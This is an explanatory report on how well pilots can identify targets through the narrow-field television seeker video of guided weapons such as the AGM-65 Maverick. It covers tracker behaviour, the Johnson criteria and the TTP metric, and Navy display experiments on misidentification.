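# How well operators can identify targets through narrow-field seeker video

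## What does an operator see when locking a missile through its seeker?

Some guided missiles and bombs carry a camera in the nose that sends live video to a screen in front of the operator, usually a pilot. The camera and the mechanism that points it form the seeker, which supplies the picture the weapon steers by. Lock-on is the moment when the operator commands the weapon to follow one object, or one patch of the picture. A circuit or piece of software called the tracker then keeps the seeker pointed at that object or patch, and the weapon flies towards it.

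The standard example is the AGM-65 Maverick, an American air-to-ground missile about two and a half metres long. Development began in 1965, after the earlier Bullpup missile performed badly in South-East Asia. Hughes Aircraft won the contract in 1968 and delivered the first production missiles in August 1972, according to the online directory entry *Raytheon (Hughes) AGM-65 Maverick*. The first two versions, the A and B models, had a television camera in the nose. Later versions use infrared cameras, laser sensors or better television cameras, but the early television models show the operator's problem most simply.

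Air Combat Command's fact sheet *AGM-65 Maverick* (2020) describes the missile as "launch-and-leave", meaning that the pilot can turn away or attack something else immediately after firing. The pilot's whole contribution therefore comes before launch. *The Many Battles of Maverick* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1983) counts 87 direct hits from the hundred Mavericks that armed forces, chiefly Israel's, had fired in combat by March 1983. But a hit rate measures how reliably the missile reaches the object under the crosshairs, so a direct hit on the wrong vehicle still counts. The question about weapons of this kind is therefore what the operator could know about the object at the moment of locking.

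### One attack, step by step

Suppose the pilot of an A-10, a single-seat attack aircraft, has a report of tanks on a road. The steps below follow the outline for the infrared Maverick missile in GAO (1983), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. The television models work in much the same way.

The attack run starts from an initial point, a known place where the pilot turns towards the target. The pilot then searches for the target area by eye, often helped by a controller's description over the radio, steering from the navigation system, or a sensor that detects a laser spot someone else is shining on the target. When the probable target area comes into view, the pilot moves the nose of the aircraft until the gunsight dot lies over it. At this stage, the pilot may have seen only dust or a row of dots on a road.

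According to the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-65 Maverick*, the pilot selects a missile, its gyroscope runs up to speed, a protective cover comes off the nose, the video circuit comes on, and the camera's view then appears on a television in the cockpit. The picture is small and in black and white, so a coloured marking on a vehicle's roof appears only as a shade of grey, if it is visible at all.

The pilot then has to find the same place again on the television screen. GAO lists this transfer from the outside view to the video as a separate step, which comes before the pilot detects a target on the display. Outside, the pilot could see the whole landscape, including the road, the river and the village, but the screen shows only a small part of it. A pilot who saw the right column through the canopy can still pick out a different group of vehicles on the screen.

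Once an object on the screen looks like the right one, the pilot either turns the aircraft or steers the seeker until the crosshairs lie over it. For the F-16, the F-16.net page *AGM-65 Maverick* has the pilot press the track switch, wait for the target and the crosshairs to line up, and release the switch. The same page puts the time the A model needed to lock at four to eight seconds. (This is an enthusiasts' site, and a reader who had worked on the missile's guidance corrected its account of who built the thing, so the timing is probably only a rough guide.)

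Before firing, the pilot checks that the lock is holding. SimHQ's *Mavericks, Rockets, and the Gun*, a guide for players of a combat flight simulator, gives some idea of this check by describing the display of the K model, a later television version. The object should sit in the gap at the center of the crosshairs. A small cross elsewhere on the screen shows where the seeker is pointing relative to the missile's own axis. The cross stays steady until the missile locks, then flashes. Both signs show that the tracker is holding an object, but not what the object is.

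The tracker can also lose the intended target, for instance because its aim drifts onto the background. Engineers call this breaklock, and haze or glint off water could cause it in the A model. If the lock holds, the pilot fires and turns away, and cannot redirect the missile whatever they notice afterwards.

The pilot does all of this while flying straight at people who may be shooting at the aircraft, so studying the screen for longer prolongs the exposure. GAO treated the time between levelling the wings and locking on as a matter of the aircraft's survival.

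### What the tracker follows

*TV Tracker Fits Gate To Target And Reads V-Angle* (1978), by the tracker engineers Thomas, Collins and Steele, describes how television trackers grew out of radar tracking in the late 1950s. One of the first, which the Norden company built in 1960, used a "gate", a rectangle laid over part of the picture. The operator set its width and height by hand and had to keep adjusting how strong a signal counted as the target. If the target changed from darker than its background to lighter, the operator had to throw a switch. In 1963 the Southern Research Institute delivered a tracker whose gate fitted itself to the outline of the contrast between target and background. After three further generations, that design became the baseline for the Maverick's guidance unit.

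In broad terms, the operator of such a tracker places the gate over a patch that is darker or lighter than its surroundings. The circuit separates the patch from the background by brightness and finds its position in the picture. If the patch has moved off centre, the seeker turns to bring it back, and the missile steers accordingly. This cycle repeats until impact. As the missile closes in, the patch grows, and the gate has to grow with it.

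The circuit can lock onto a patch without identifying what it is. A tank on pale sand makes a compact dark shape with a clean edge, but so does a bush, a bus or a burned-out truck, and any of them can give a good lock. A clump of scrub against bright ground may well give a better lock than a tank under trees, because the tank and the leaves appear in nearly the same grey and there is no edge for the gate to fit.

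The "target image" that a Maverick missile tracks is whatever lay under the crosshairs when the pilot gave the command to lock. Some descriptions make the missile sound more capable than it is. The directory entry *Raytheon (Hughes) AGM-65 Maverick*, for example, describes it as constantly matching its camera image to the locked target image, which can wrongly suggest that the missile carries a picture of a tank.

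In 1983 Air & Space Forces Magazine, whose publisher is an association that supports the Air Force, defended the Maverick missile against a run of hostile press coverage but conceded that the television version could not find a camouflaged tank that blends into green vegetation. It also conceded that no device then in existence could distinguish an enemy tank from a friendly one at any reasonable standoff range, meaning a distance that keeps the aircraft clear of the defences. "Target selection is the pilot's responsibility," the article concluded. Since the article was defending the missile, it seems safe to accept that the pilot does all of the judging and the missile only follows the chosen target.

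### Why the B model doubled the magnification

If the person does the judging, a lot depends on the picture. Two properties of it matter most here.

The operator sees only what is within the seeker's field of view, the angle of the scene that the sensor shows at one time. The F-16.net page *AGM-65 Maverick* lists a field of view of five degrees for the A model and two and a half for the B model, and compares them to 200 mm and 400 mm telephoto lenses on a 35 mm camera.

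The other is the number of scan lines. A television of that era drew its picture as a stack of horizontal lines and could not show vertical detail smaller than the height of one line. The USAF Test Pilot School textbook *Electro-Optical Systems* (1995) gives the standard for American television-guided weapons as 525 lines per frame at thirty frames a second. In its worked example, American broadcast television, about 485 of the 525 lines carry the picture.

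The F-16.net page gives the A model's practical lock-on range as about three nautical miles, or 5.5 kilometres. At that distance, a five-degree field of view is about 480 metres across. If 485 lines cover that field from top to bottom, each line covers roughly one metre, and a tank two and a half metres tall occupies two or three lines. The B model halves the angle, so each line covers half a metre and the same tank occupies about five. These are best-case figures for both missiles because they leave out haze, vibration and optical blur. Experiments are needed to determine how many lines a person needs to tell a tank from a truck, but two or three fairly clearly provide little detail.

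The A model's pilot could get a bigger image only by flying closer. The directory entry *Raytheon (Hughes) AGM-65 Maverick* says the B model was introduced because the small picture forced an unnecessarily close approach. To match the B model's view from 5.5 kilometres, an A model has to come in to 2.75 kilometres, which takes about eighteen more seconds at 300 knots. The designers had little choice but to use a longer lens because, as USAF Test Pilot School explains, it is the only way to get more detail at a given range when the number of lines is fixed.

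The longer lens shows less of the target's surroundings, because halving the angle in both directions leaves a quarter of the area on the screen. The infrared Maverick that came next let the pilot choose between a 3-degree and a 1.5-degree view. Major Nick Nicolai, one of its test pilots, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would do as much as he could in the wide view before switching to the narrow one for more detail.

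### Four things that "identify" can mean

Air Combat Command says the B model's magnification "enables the pilot to identify and lock on to smaller and more distant targets". Much of the confusion about these weapons comes from the word "identify". Engineers divide identification into levels, following John Johnson, a US Army researcher who measured how much detail observers needed for each. USAF Test Pilot School introduces the levels with an object that looks like a "blob" from very far away. As the observer moves closer, they can make out its shape, then tell its class, then name it.

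Take one dark blob on a desert road.

Detection means judging that an object of possible military interest is present, for example that a blob is probably a vehicle rather than a rock or a shadow. Recognition means judging its class. The pilot might recognise the blob as a tank rather than a truck because it is low and wide and a turret breaks the outline. (Johnson also had a level between these two, orientation, for telling which way the object lies.) Identification means judging its exact type, such as a Soviet T-62, from details like the shape of the turret and the spacing of the wheels. Each judgement needs finer detail than the one before, so as an aircraft closes in there will normally be a stretch of the approach where the pilot can recognise a tank but not identify it.

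Even a correct identification of a tank's type leaves open the most important question, which is whose tank it is. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and Syria both owned T-62s, and Syria had joined the coalition against Iraq, so a pilot who correctly named the type would still not have known whose tank it was. The textbook blurs this distinction slightly, because its two examples of identification are "T34 tank" and "friendly jeep", and "friendly" describes the jeep's owner. However many scan lines the picture has, it may not show who owns the tank, whether the crew has abandoned it, or whether friendly troops captured it that morning.

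Positive identification, the military standard that covers these further matters, requires reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful target. How certain that has to be is a legal question, which discussions have tended to treat as a single fixed threshold, according to Schmitt and Schauss's *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019). The glossary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) defines the term by its methods, which include visual recognition, electronic sensors and the coded radio systems with which friendly forces answer a challenge. Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, the commander sets the minimum requirements for attacks on urgent targets, and meeting them may take data from several sensors or sources. For the T-62 on the road, a controller on the ground might confirm that no friendly armour is within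 ten kilometres, giving the pilot decisive information that was not on the screen.

The Air Force encountered this problem in its own planning for the Maverick. Its October 1979 operating concept required positive identification of friendly and enemy targets before a pilot used either the television or the infrared missile in close support of troops. GAO found that Tactical Air Command rewrote the passage for the infrared missile in January 1983. The new text named ways to tell friend from foe without relying on the seeker, such as laser designation of the target and instructions from forward air controllers. Nicolai also relied on more than a vehicle's appearance, paying attention to where the tanks were pointing and how they were positioned relative to one another.

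### When the picture comes back in flight

Some weapons let the operator judge the target after release. The GBU-15 glide bomb and the Navy's SLAM missile could carry the same infrared seeker as the later Mavericks, and both send its picture back by radio, so an operator in an aircraft can watch the target grow and choose or correct the aim point as the weapon approaches. Small drones that a pilot flies using a nose camera work the same way. In the 1990s Raytheon, which had taken over the Maverick, proposed a version called Longhorn with a data link and optional lock-on after launch, but it never went into development.

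With a radio link, the operator can decide after launch, when the target covers more lines of the video. The number of lines doubles each time the distance halves, but the time left to act halves too. An operator who realises late in the flight that what looked like a tank is a bus also needs somewhere harmless to steer the weapon and a link that holds until it gets there.

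## How much detail does identification take, and at what range does a seeker show it?

In the late 1950s, John Johnson studied how much detail a person needs to tell a tank from a truck. The US Army was developing image intensifiers, which brighten a dim scene for soldiers at night, and wanted to predict how far a soldier could see through a new one without field-testing every device with every vehicle. Johnson presented his method at a symposium at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, in October 1958. Engineers still use the resulting numbers, called the Johnson criteria, although the Army has since moved to a better method.

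### What Johnson did

Johnson used patterns of dark and light bars to stand in for vehicles. His observers looked through an image intensifier at scale models of military targets and at bar patterns of the same contrast. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes the procedure. Johnson moved a target to the range at which an observer could barely detect it. He then made the bars finer until the observer could barely separate them at that range, and counted how many pairs of bars would fit into the target's smaller dimension, which for a vehicle is usually its height. He repeated this for the points at which the observer could tell which way the target faced, what class it belonged to and exactly what it was.

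A cycle is one dark bar and one light bar. "Six cycles across a tank" means the picture is sharp enough to separate six dark bars from six light ones within the height of the tank, though nobody has to see bars on the tank itself.

The averages were 1.0 cycle for detection, 1.4 for orientation, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. Johnson used nine targets, all in side view: three kinds of tank, a truck, a half-track, a jeep, a command car, a howitzer and a standing soldier. Identification took 5.0 cycles for the half-track, 6.0 or 7.0 for the tanks, and 8.0 for the truck and the soldier. These figures held whatever the target's contrast, as long as the bars had the same contrast. An engineer could therefore measure how well a device showed bars in a laboratory and work out from that how well it would show tanks.

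The evidence behind Johnson's numbers is thinner than their later fame suggests. Donohue, who reviewed them for the US Air Force, complained that Johnson had published averages without the individual readings and had not described the observers' experience or qualifications. Johnson also did not define "recognition" or "identification", and did not describe the backgrounds behind his models. According to *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, a 2015 Sandia National Laboratories review by Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, the figures were a rough way to quantify the problem, and nobody at first expected people outside the Army's night-vision branch to use them.

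### What N50 means

In 1974 Johnson and Walter Lawson extended the method to thermal imagers, which form a picture from differences in emitted heat. They restated each threshold as the number of cycles at which half of observers' judgements are correct, which engineers write as N50. They also lowered the recognition threshold from 4.0 cycles to 3.0, and warned readers not to treat any of the values as rigid.

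The values kept moving as the Army collected more data. Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001), in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems*, give the history from inside the Army laboratory that did the work. The main sets of values, in cycles, are:

| Judgement | Johnson, 1958 | Johnson and Lawson, 1974 | Early Army thermal model | ACQUIRE, the Army's 1990 model |
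|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Aiming a missile | none | none | 2.5 | none |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Identification | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

(The last column is not quite comparable with the others. ACQUIRE counts cycles across the square root of the target's visible area, which for an armoured vehicle is usually more than its height.)

An N50 of 6.4 means that at 6.4 cycles of detail, people identify a vehicle correctly in half of their judgements and give a wrong answer or none in the other half.

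Whether a failed identification is a wrong answer or a missing one depends on the rules of the test. In the field exercises behind the early Army model, the experimenters told observers to respond only when they were very confident, so in most of the failures the observer presumably gave no answer. In the Army's later laboratory tests, observers had to name one of the vehicles on a list, so every failure was a wrong name. A pilot who holds fire when unsure resembles the field observers, but one who feels obliged to decide resembles the laboratory observers, and the situation is then much more dangerous at the same N50.

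Some correct answers are also lucky guesses. According to *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), an observer choosing between a tank, a truck and an armoured personnel carrier would be right a third of the time by guessing. Removing the lucky guesses raises the N50 for this choice from 3 cycles to about 5.4. Older tables list one or two cycles as the requirement for telling wheeled vehicles from tracked ones half the time, but guessing between the two would be right just as often.

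For other levels of detail, engineers use a curve. If $N$ is the number of cycles that the picture puts across the target, Sjaardema and colleagues give the probability of a correct judgement, with unlimited time to look, as

$$P = \frac{(N/N_{50})^{E}}{1 + (N/N_{50})^{E}}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,\frac{N}{N_{50}}$$

When $N$ equals $N_{50}$, the probability of success is 50 per cent. It rises to about 94 per cent with twice as many cycles and falls to about 11 per cent with half as many. Reaching 90 per cent takes 1.75 times $N_{50}$, which for identification on Johnson's figures means 11.2 cycles rather than 6.4.

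### Turning cycles into kilometres

A vehicle of height $h$ at range $R$ takes up an angle of about $h/R$ radians. (A radian is about 57 degrees.) Suppose the seeker's picture covers an angle of $\theta$ radians from top to bottom and has $n$ displayed lines. Each radian of the scene then gets $n/\theta$ lines, so the number of lines on target is

$$L = \frac{h}{R} \times \frac{n}{\theta} = \frac{h \times n}{R \times \theta}$$

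A cycle needs at least two lines, one for the dark bar and one for the light, so $N$ is at best $L/2$. Rearranging gives the range at which the picture provides a chosen number of cycles:

$$R = \frac{h \times n}{2N \times \theta}$$

Take a vehicle 2.3 metres high, a picture of 485 displayed lines and a vertical field of view of 2.5 degrees, which is 0.0436 radians. This is close to the view from the B model of the Maverick missile. The vehicle covers 25.6 lines at one kilometre, half as many at two, and so on. With Johnson's 1958 averages, the ranges for a 50 per cent chance are:

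| Judgement | Cycles | Lines on target | Range, 2.5-degree field | Range, 5-degree field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 2.0 | 12.8 km | 6.4 km |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 km | 1.6 km |
| Identification | 6.4 | 12.8 | 2.0 km | 1.0 km |

With the narrower field, an observer has a better than even chance of detecting a target but a less than even chance of identifying its type for nearly eleven kilometres of the approach. The aircraft or missile has to come within about 1.1 kilometres for a 90 per cent chance of identification.

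Detection range is 6.4 times identification range for any vehicle height, lens or number of lines, because the same factors multiply both. A longer lens that halves the field of view from 5 degrees to 2.5 extends identification range from 1.0 to 2.0 kilometres, but the stretch in which the operator can see an object but not identify it also grows, from 5.4 kilometres to 10.8. An operator who uses the longer lens to attack from further away, as the designers of the B model intended, may know no more about the target than before.

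The formula can also be applied to the A model Maverick's practical lock-on range of about 5.5 kilometres. With its 5-degree field, the vehicle covers 2.3 lines at that distance, or about 1.2 cycles. The curve then gives a 63 per cent chance of detection, 3 per cent of recognition and 1 per cent of identification. The B model's view from the same place raises the last two to about 16 and 5 per cent. (The small percentages probably aren't accurate, since the curve came from thermal imagers and these values lie far from its middle. "Rarely" is about as precise as they deserve.)

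A tracker needs only contrast, so it might well hold the object at such ranges. The Army's early thermal model offers some support for this, because it required less detail for aiming than for recognising a target. Ratches and colleagues set the aiming threshold, at which a missile gunner could place the crosshairs accurately enough to fire, at 2.5 cycles, against 4.0 for recognition and 8.0 for identification. In the 2.5-degree example, 2.5 cycles corresponds to 5.1 kilometres. At that range about half of gunners could aim well enough to fire, fewer than one in five would correctly judge the vehicle's class, and about one in thirty would name its type. Placing crosshairs through a sight is only a rough stand-in for getting a seeker to lock.

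### What shortens these ranges

The worked example assumes a perfect camera, clear air and a target that stands out well from its background. It also allows only two lines per cycle, which is the minimum, because a real television rarely lines up one scan line with each bar. Sjaardema and colleagues report that R. A. Erickson, who measured how well observers recognised targets on television, estimated in 1978 that his system used about three lines per cycle. At three lines per cycle, every range in the table falls by a third, and the identification range with the 2.5-degree field drops from 2.0 kilometres to 1.3.

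Haze lowers the contrast between a vehicle and its background, and each further kilometre of air removes the same fraction of what remains. If each kilometre lets through 80 per cent of the contrast, 64 per cent remains at 2.0 kilometres but less than 6 per cent at 12.8 kilometres. A vehicle with a contrast of 0.3 at close range would then have less than 0.02 at 12.8 kilometres, and 0.02 is the minimum for acquiring a target in an Army war game that Ratches and colleagues describe. Such haze makes the long detection range largely unattainable but reduces contrast much less at the shorter identification range. The two ranges move closer together, though operators still detect a target before they can identify it.

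Blur comes from the optics and the detector's limited resolution, while noise is the random speckle that appears when the sensor receives too little light or heat. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs demonstrate the effect of both by degrading a photograph of a hillside town, where the low-contrast details vanish but the high-contrast ones survive. With a tank on a pale, sandy road, the strong edge between hull and road may well remain while the faint shading around the turret and wheels disappears. The pilot can then still lock onto the dark shape but can't see the details that distinguish one type of tank from another.

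The detail a pilot can see also depends on the brightness of the cockpit display. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs note that at night, pilots flying without night-vision goggles turn their displays down to between 0.1 and 0.3 foot-lamberts (a unit of brightness) to keep their eyes adapted to the dark. Ordinary daytime vision starts at around 10 foot-lamberts. In dim light the eye is much worse at separating similar greys, so the pilot misses some of the detail that the seeker has captured.

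Detecting a target takes more detail when there is more clutter, meaning background objects that compete with the target. Schmieder and Weathersby measured clutter by dividing a scene into squares about twice as wide as the target was high and averaging how much the brightness varied within each. Donohue reports that detecting a target half the time took 0.5 cycles in low clutter, 1.0 in moderate clutter and 2.5 in high clutter. In the worked example, those values give detection ranges of 25.6, 12.8 and 5.1 kilometres. Johnson's single figure of 1.0 roughly matches the moderate case.

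The detail needed also depends on the viewing angle. Johnson showed all nine of his targets broadside, and a tank shows more of its distinctive parts, such as the road wheels and the gun, from the side than from the front. When Johnson and Lawson tested models of ships in 1974, recognising a battleship took about 3 cycles from most angles and 5.5 from nearly head-on. These trials had only one observer, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

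### Why the Army replaced the method

Johnson's method rates a camera only by the finest bar pattern that an observer can see through it at the target's contrast. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, called Johnson's criteria "fundamentally flawed" because this measure does not reflect how well the camera shows coarser detail.

The flaw mattered less in 1958, when a camera that could show finer bars would generally also show coarse ones with better contrast, so the single number was a fair guide to the whole picture. That no longer holds for digital cameras, which divide the scene into a fixed grid of samples, because the finest visible bars depend largely on the spacing of the grid. Software can also sharpen edges, which may help an observer without changing the finest bars visible, and Johnson's method cannot predict that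 benefit.

The replacement, the targeting task performance metric, starts from measurements of human sight. In a typical experiment, an observer sees two patches, one blank and one with faint bars, and has to say which has the bars. The experimenter lowers the contrast until the observer is right only 75 per cent of the time, which is the score expected from someone who sees the bars half the time and guesses otherwise. Repeating this with bars of different widths gives a curve of the smallest contrast the eye can see at each width. The model then adjusts this curve for a particular camera and display. Blur, noise and a dim screen all raise the contrast needed to see the bars.

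The next step compares the target's contrast with this threshold at every width of bar. If $C$ is the target's contrast and $T(f)$ is the threshold for bars of fineness $f$, in cycles per milliradian (an angle that covers one metre at a distance of one kilometre), the metric is

$$\text{TTP} = \int \sqrt{\frac{C}{T(f)}}\; df$$

taken over all the widths at which the target's contrast exceeds the threshold. Johnson's method amounts to replacing the square root with 1, so that contrast just above the threshold counts for as much as contrast far above it. The square root gives credit for extra contrast, but less and less of it.

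Suppose two cameras both show bars as fine as 2 cycles per milliradian. The target's contrast is 4 times the threshold at every coarser width through the first camera, and 1.44 times through the second. This is a simplification, because real thresholds vary with the width. Johnson's method gives both cameras a score of 2. The new metric gives the first a score of 2 × 2 = 4 and the second 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Predicted range is proportional to the score, so an observer with the first camera should be able to do the same task from two-thirds further away.

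The model multiplies the score by the target's size, taken as the square root of its visible area, and divides by the range. It then converts the result to a probability by comparing it with V50, the counterpart of N50, using a curve of the same form as before but with $E = 1.51 + 0.24\,(N/V_{50})$.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs tested both methods on soldiers who had experience with thermal imagers. The soldiers learned to identify twelve tracked military vehicles from twelve angles and had to score at least 95 per cent on a test before taking part. The experimenters then blurred the images, added noise or reduced the contrast, and an average of about fifteen soldiers named the vehicles in each experiment. For images without visible sampling effects, the new metric's predicted probabilities were off by 0.046 on average and 0.21 at worst, compared with 0.1 and 0.32 for Johnson's.

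Johnson's method consistently underestimated performance in a simulation of a digital thermal camera with 256 by 256 detectors, so a modern digital seeker may do somewhat better than his figures imply. With noisy images, the method overestimates performance. Ratches and colleagues note that, without a contrast limit, the Johnson-based Army model would predict identification at a contrast of only 0.002.

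Using the new metric changes the range in the worked example very little at the 50 per cent point. Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen (2004), in *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*, found that one Johnson cycle corresponds to about 2.7 cycles under the new metric for recognition and identification. Both the score and the threshold go up, so the range stays roughly the same where the old method worked reasonably well.

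The larger change is in how quickly the chance of a correct judgement rises as the observer gets closer. Moving to half the distance at which the chance is 50 per cent raises it to 94 per cent on the old curve, but only to 80 per cent on the new one.

Even that is a little generous, because the model leaves out ordinary mistakes. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that groups of trained soldiers never averaged above about 90 per cent correct, however good the picture, although some individuals did. Prizes for the best scores seemed to motivate the soldiers but did not remove the errors. With this mistake rate and a one-in-twelve chance of a lucky guess restored, the new curve predicts that soldiers will name about 74 per cent of vehicles correctly at half the 50 per cent range. In the example with the 2.5-degree field, about a quarter of the answers would still be wrong at one kilometre. Vollmerhausen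 and Jacobs did not know whether people make mistakes at the same rate in the field.

The new metric still describes the picture, not the vehicle. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say that the range at which a sensor can identify a Russian T-72 tank depends on what else the tank might be. When they cut their set of twelve vehicles to nine by removing three that resembled others, V50 fell from 23.3 cycles to 20.0, which lengthens the range by about a sixth with the same camera. Each group of vehicles therefore needs its own V50, set by experiment. *Guidance on methods and parameters for Army target acquisition models* (2007) describes how the Army designed such experiments and calculated new values for several sets of targets.

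In one of the 2004 experiments, the people who built the model used a different set of images for each level of blur, and the sharp set happened to contain easier views. This made the metric appear to underestimate how well observers would do with sharp pictures at low contrast. When the experimenters swapped the sets, the underestimate disappeared.

### How well do the predictions hold outside the laboratory?

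Ratches and colleagues report that the field performance of early thermal imagers came within about 20 per cent of the predicted range for a given probability. On that basis, the two-kilometre figure for identification would mean between 1.6 and 2.4 kilometres. The Air Force wanted range forecasts accurate to 20 per cent for planning attacks, but Donohue thought it highly unlikely that Johnson's criteria could provide them without significant changes.

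The Army and Donohue may both be right, because they were judging different things. The Army's comparison concerned groups of observers looking at generic targets through imagers that the engineers understood well, while Donohue asked about forecasts for scenes and weather that nobody had measured in advance. Some of the agreement between the Army's predictions and the field data is also a result of fitting. An expert often had to choose the N50 and the target dimension for a particular task, and the laboratory changed its N50 values to fit the field data when it introduced a new version of the model.

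Later data suggest how far off such a forecast could be. Sjaardema and colleagues summarise a 1998 collection of tests by an analyst named Mazz. For thermal imagers, the N50 for detection ranged from 0.75 to 4.1 cycles across 24 tests, leaving out one extreme result. For visible-light systems, it ranged from 0.72 to 11.7 across eight tests, with an average of about 4.6. Since range varies inversely with N50, the visible-light figures alone imply a sixteenfold spread in detection range. The tests differed in terrain, targets, time limits and much else, so the spread doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong, but it does make 12.8 kilometres a poor guide for any particular desert road. Forecasts can also underestimate range. In 1973, Navy pilots over the Mediterranean detected ships from further away than an Air Force laboratory had predicted.

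The identification range is probably more reliable than the detection range, since clutter and haze affect it less, but it still depends on the conventions for cycle count and target size. Using the ACQUIRE value of 6.0 cycles with an average vehicle size of 3.1 metres, instead of 6.4 cycles and a height of 2.3 metres, increases it from 2.0 kilometres to 2.9. Under all of these adjustments, the thresholds stay in the same order and the gap between the first and the last remains large.

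All of these models predict the average performance of a group, but a missile usually has one operator. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that, after more than half a century of work, no model fully accounts for the differences between observers and no experiment has fully measured them. Ratches and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that the Army's model never included training, motivation or reward. Mazz found that real people varied much more than simulated observers who had the same average performance but differed only by chance. Herschel Self, who studied how people search images, found that some observers were consistently two to three times faster than others across dozens of targets.

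People also differ in how sure they want to be before they answer. In Valeton and Bijl's 1995 tests, military observers responded more quickly, while civilians tended to wait until they were certain. A group's N50 doesn't indicate which of these tendencies a particular operator has.

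## How well did aircrew identify targets on television displays?

Between 1968 and 1980, researchers at the US Naval Weapons Center in China Lake, California, tested how well people could identify vehicles and ships on television screens. The Navy was developing missiles that send a picture from the nose to an operator, and its engineers wanted to know how large and detailed that picture had to be. The researchers showed model targets on a 525-line television, counted the scan lines across them and scored the answers. In several experiments they recorded how often people chose the wrong target, and in one they recorded how often people preferred not to choose, so the results are still useful even though the televisions are obsolete.

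### Ten lines and fourteen minutes of arc

Erickson and Hemingway (1970), in *Image Identification on Television*, ran four experiments. The first used sixteen line-drawn symbols. The second used side views of nine model military vehicles against plain grey, and the third showed the same vehicles from about 30 degrees above, on a terrain model with either sandy ground or foliage behind them. In the fourth, observers looked directly at the photographs from the third, which gave a measure of how much the television impaired identification.

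Eight or nine men took part in each main test, a mix of Navy pilots and civilian employees with unusually sharp eyesight. Each had a card above the screen with pictures of all the possible targets. He could look for as long as he liked but had to name one, even if he was guessing.

The researchers varied the number of scan lines across a vehicle by using photographs in which it was larger or smaller, and separately varied its apparent size by sliding the monitor along rails, towards or away from the observer. They measured apparent size as the angle that the vehicle's height takes up at the eye, in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). A 3-millimetre object seen from 70 centimetres away takes up about 14 minutes.

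In the terrain experiment, accuracy fell quickly below 10 lines, but there was no statistically reliable difference between 10 and 15 lines. Accuracy also rose with apparent size up to 14 minutes of arc, the largest size tested. Erickson and Hemingway concluded that a vehicle needs at least 10 lines and more than 14 minutes of arc for a high probability of identification.

That probability depends on the ground behind the vehicle. With 10 or more lines and about 14 minutes of arc, the men were right 93 per cent of the time against foliage but only 75 per cent against sand. At 6 minutes, these fell to about 75 and 55 per cent. Sand was probably harder because the sunlit parts of a vehicle appeared the same shade as the ground, so the observer could not see the whole outline as one shape. When the same men looked at the photographs directly, they identified nearly all the vehicles at the largest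 size, on sand as well as foliage, so the photographs contained enough detail and the television lost some of it.

The background also affected which vehicles were hard to identify. A small tank was the easiest of the nine vehicles to identify against foliage but the second hardest against sand, so experience with a vehicle in one landscape may be a poor guide to identifying it in another.

Ten lines is at most five cycles, fewer than the 6.4 that Johnson's observers needed. The men at China Lake probably did better because their task was easier. Every target was one of nine vehicles they had practised on, and they had pictures of all nine in front of them.

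In the earlier example of a seeker with a 2.5-degree field, the vehicle covers 6 lines at 4.3 kilometres and 10 lines at about 2.6 kilometres. An aircraft at 300 knots flies from the first range to the second in eleven seconds. The A model Maverick shows about two lines at its lock-on range, which is fewer than Erickson and Hemingway tried with any vehicle.

### Why enlarging a coarse picture does not rescue it

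The number of lines covering a target determines how much detail the picture contains, and the target's apparent size determines how much of that detail the eye can separate. If a truck is six lines tall, the cab, the bed and the wheels get about two lines each, and anything much smaller than a line blends into its surroundings. Moving closer to the screen or using a bigger one makes the lines look thicker but adds no detail, so the observer still can't see the shape of the radiator. If the screen is too small or too far away, the observer sees only a speck, even when the truck covers plenty of lines.

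Erickson and Hemingway could separate these effects because they had scores for the same photographs with and without the television. At each apparent size, they divided the television score by the direct-view score:

| Lines across the vehicle | Foliage background | Sandy background |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72% | 48% |
| 10 or 15 | 92% | 76% |

The share of identifications lost to the coarse television picture hardly changed with apparent size, because a larger image improved results by about the same proportion on television as in photographs. At 14 minutes of arc, aircrew were almost always right with the photographs, but on television they would still have failed to identify a vehicle spanning six lines on sand about half the time.

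Simple symbols behaved differently. Combining their first experiment with earlier work, Erickson and Hemingway found that an observer could trade lines for size within limits. For 95 per cent correct, the number of lines $S$ and the height in minutes of arc $A$ roughly satisfied

$$S \times A = 90$$

so nine lines at 10 minutes did as well as six lines at 15. (The rule held only between about 8 and 16 minutes.) A triangle remains a triangle when it is coarse, provided it is large enough to see. The rule broke down for vehicles, whose identity depends on smaller features, and it would be a mistake to carry a display standard for map symbols over to a missile seeker.

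Together, the two requirements limit how far the operator can sit from the screen. The picture on the 9-inch monitor in these experiments was 4.8 inches high, so a vehicle ten lines high was about 2.5 millimetres tall. It takes up at least 14 minutes of arc only if the operator's eyes are within about 62 centimetres of the screen. If the picture were half as high, they would have to be within 31 centimetres, which is awkward for a pilot strapped into a seat.

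Daylight may make targets on a television display harder to identify. To match direct viewing, the vehicles on the laboratory television had to look 1.2 to 2.1 times as large, depending on the background and the accuracy required. Erickson and Hemingway cite an earlier experiment, in a cockpit under normal daylight, in which the figure was 2.6 to 4.0.

In *Dynamic Televisual Target Detection and Identification*, Bruns, Bittner and Stevenson (1972) tested the effect of viewing distance with a moving picture. They worked at a different Navy laboratory, the Naval Missile Center at Point Mugu. Sixteen observers watched recordings of a simulated television-guided weapon diving at model buildings, and pressed a button to identify which of five building shapes they saw. Each observer sat at four distances from the screen, which took up 9 degrees of their view at the farthest and 18 at the closest.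 Sitting closer made no significant difference to accuracy or to the range at which they answered.

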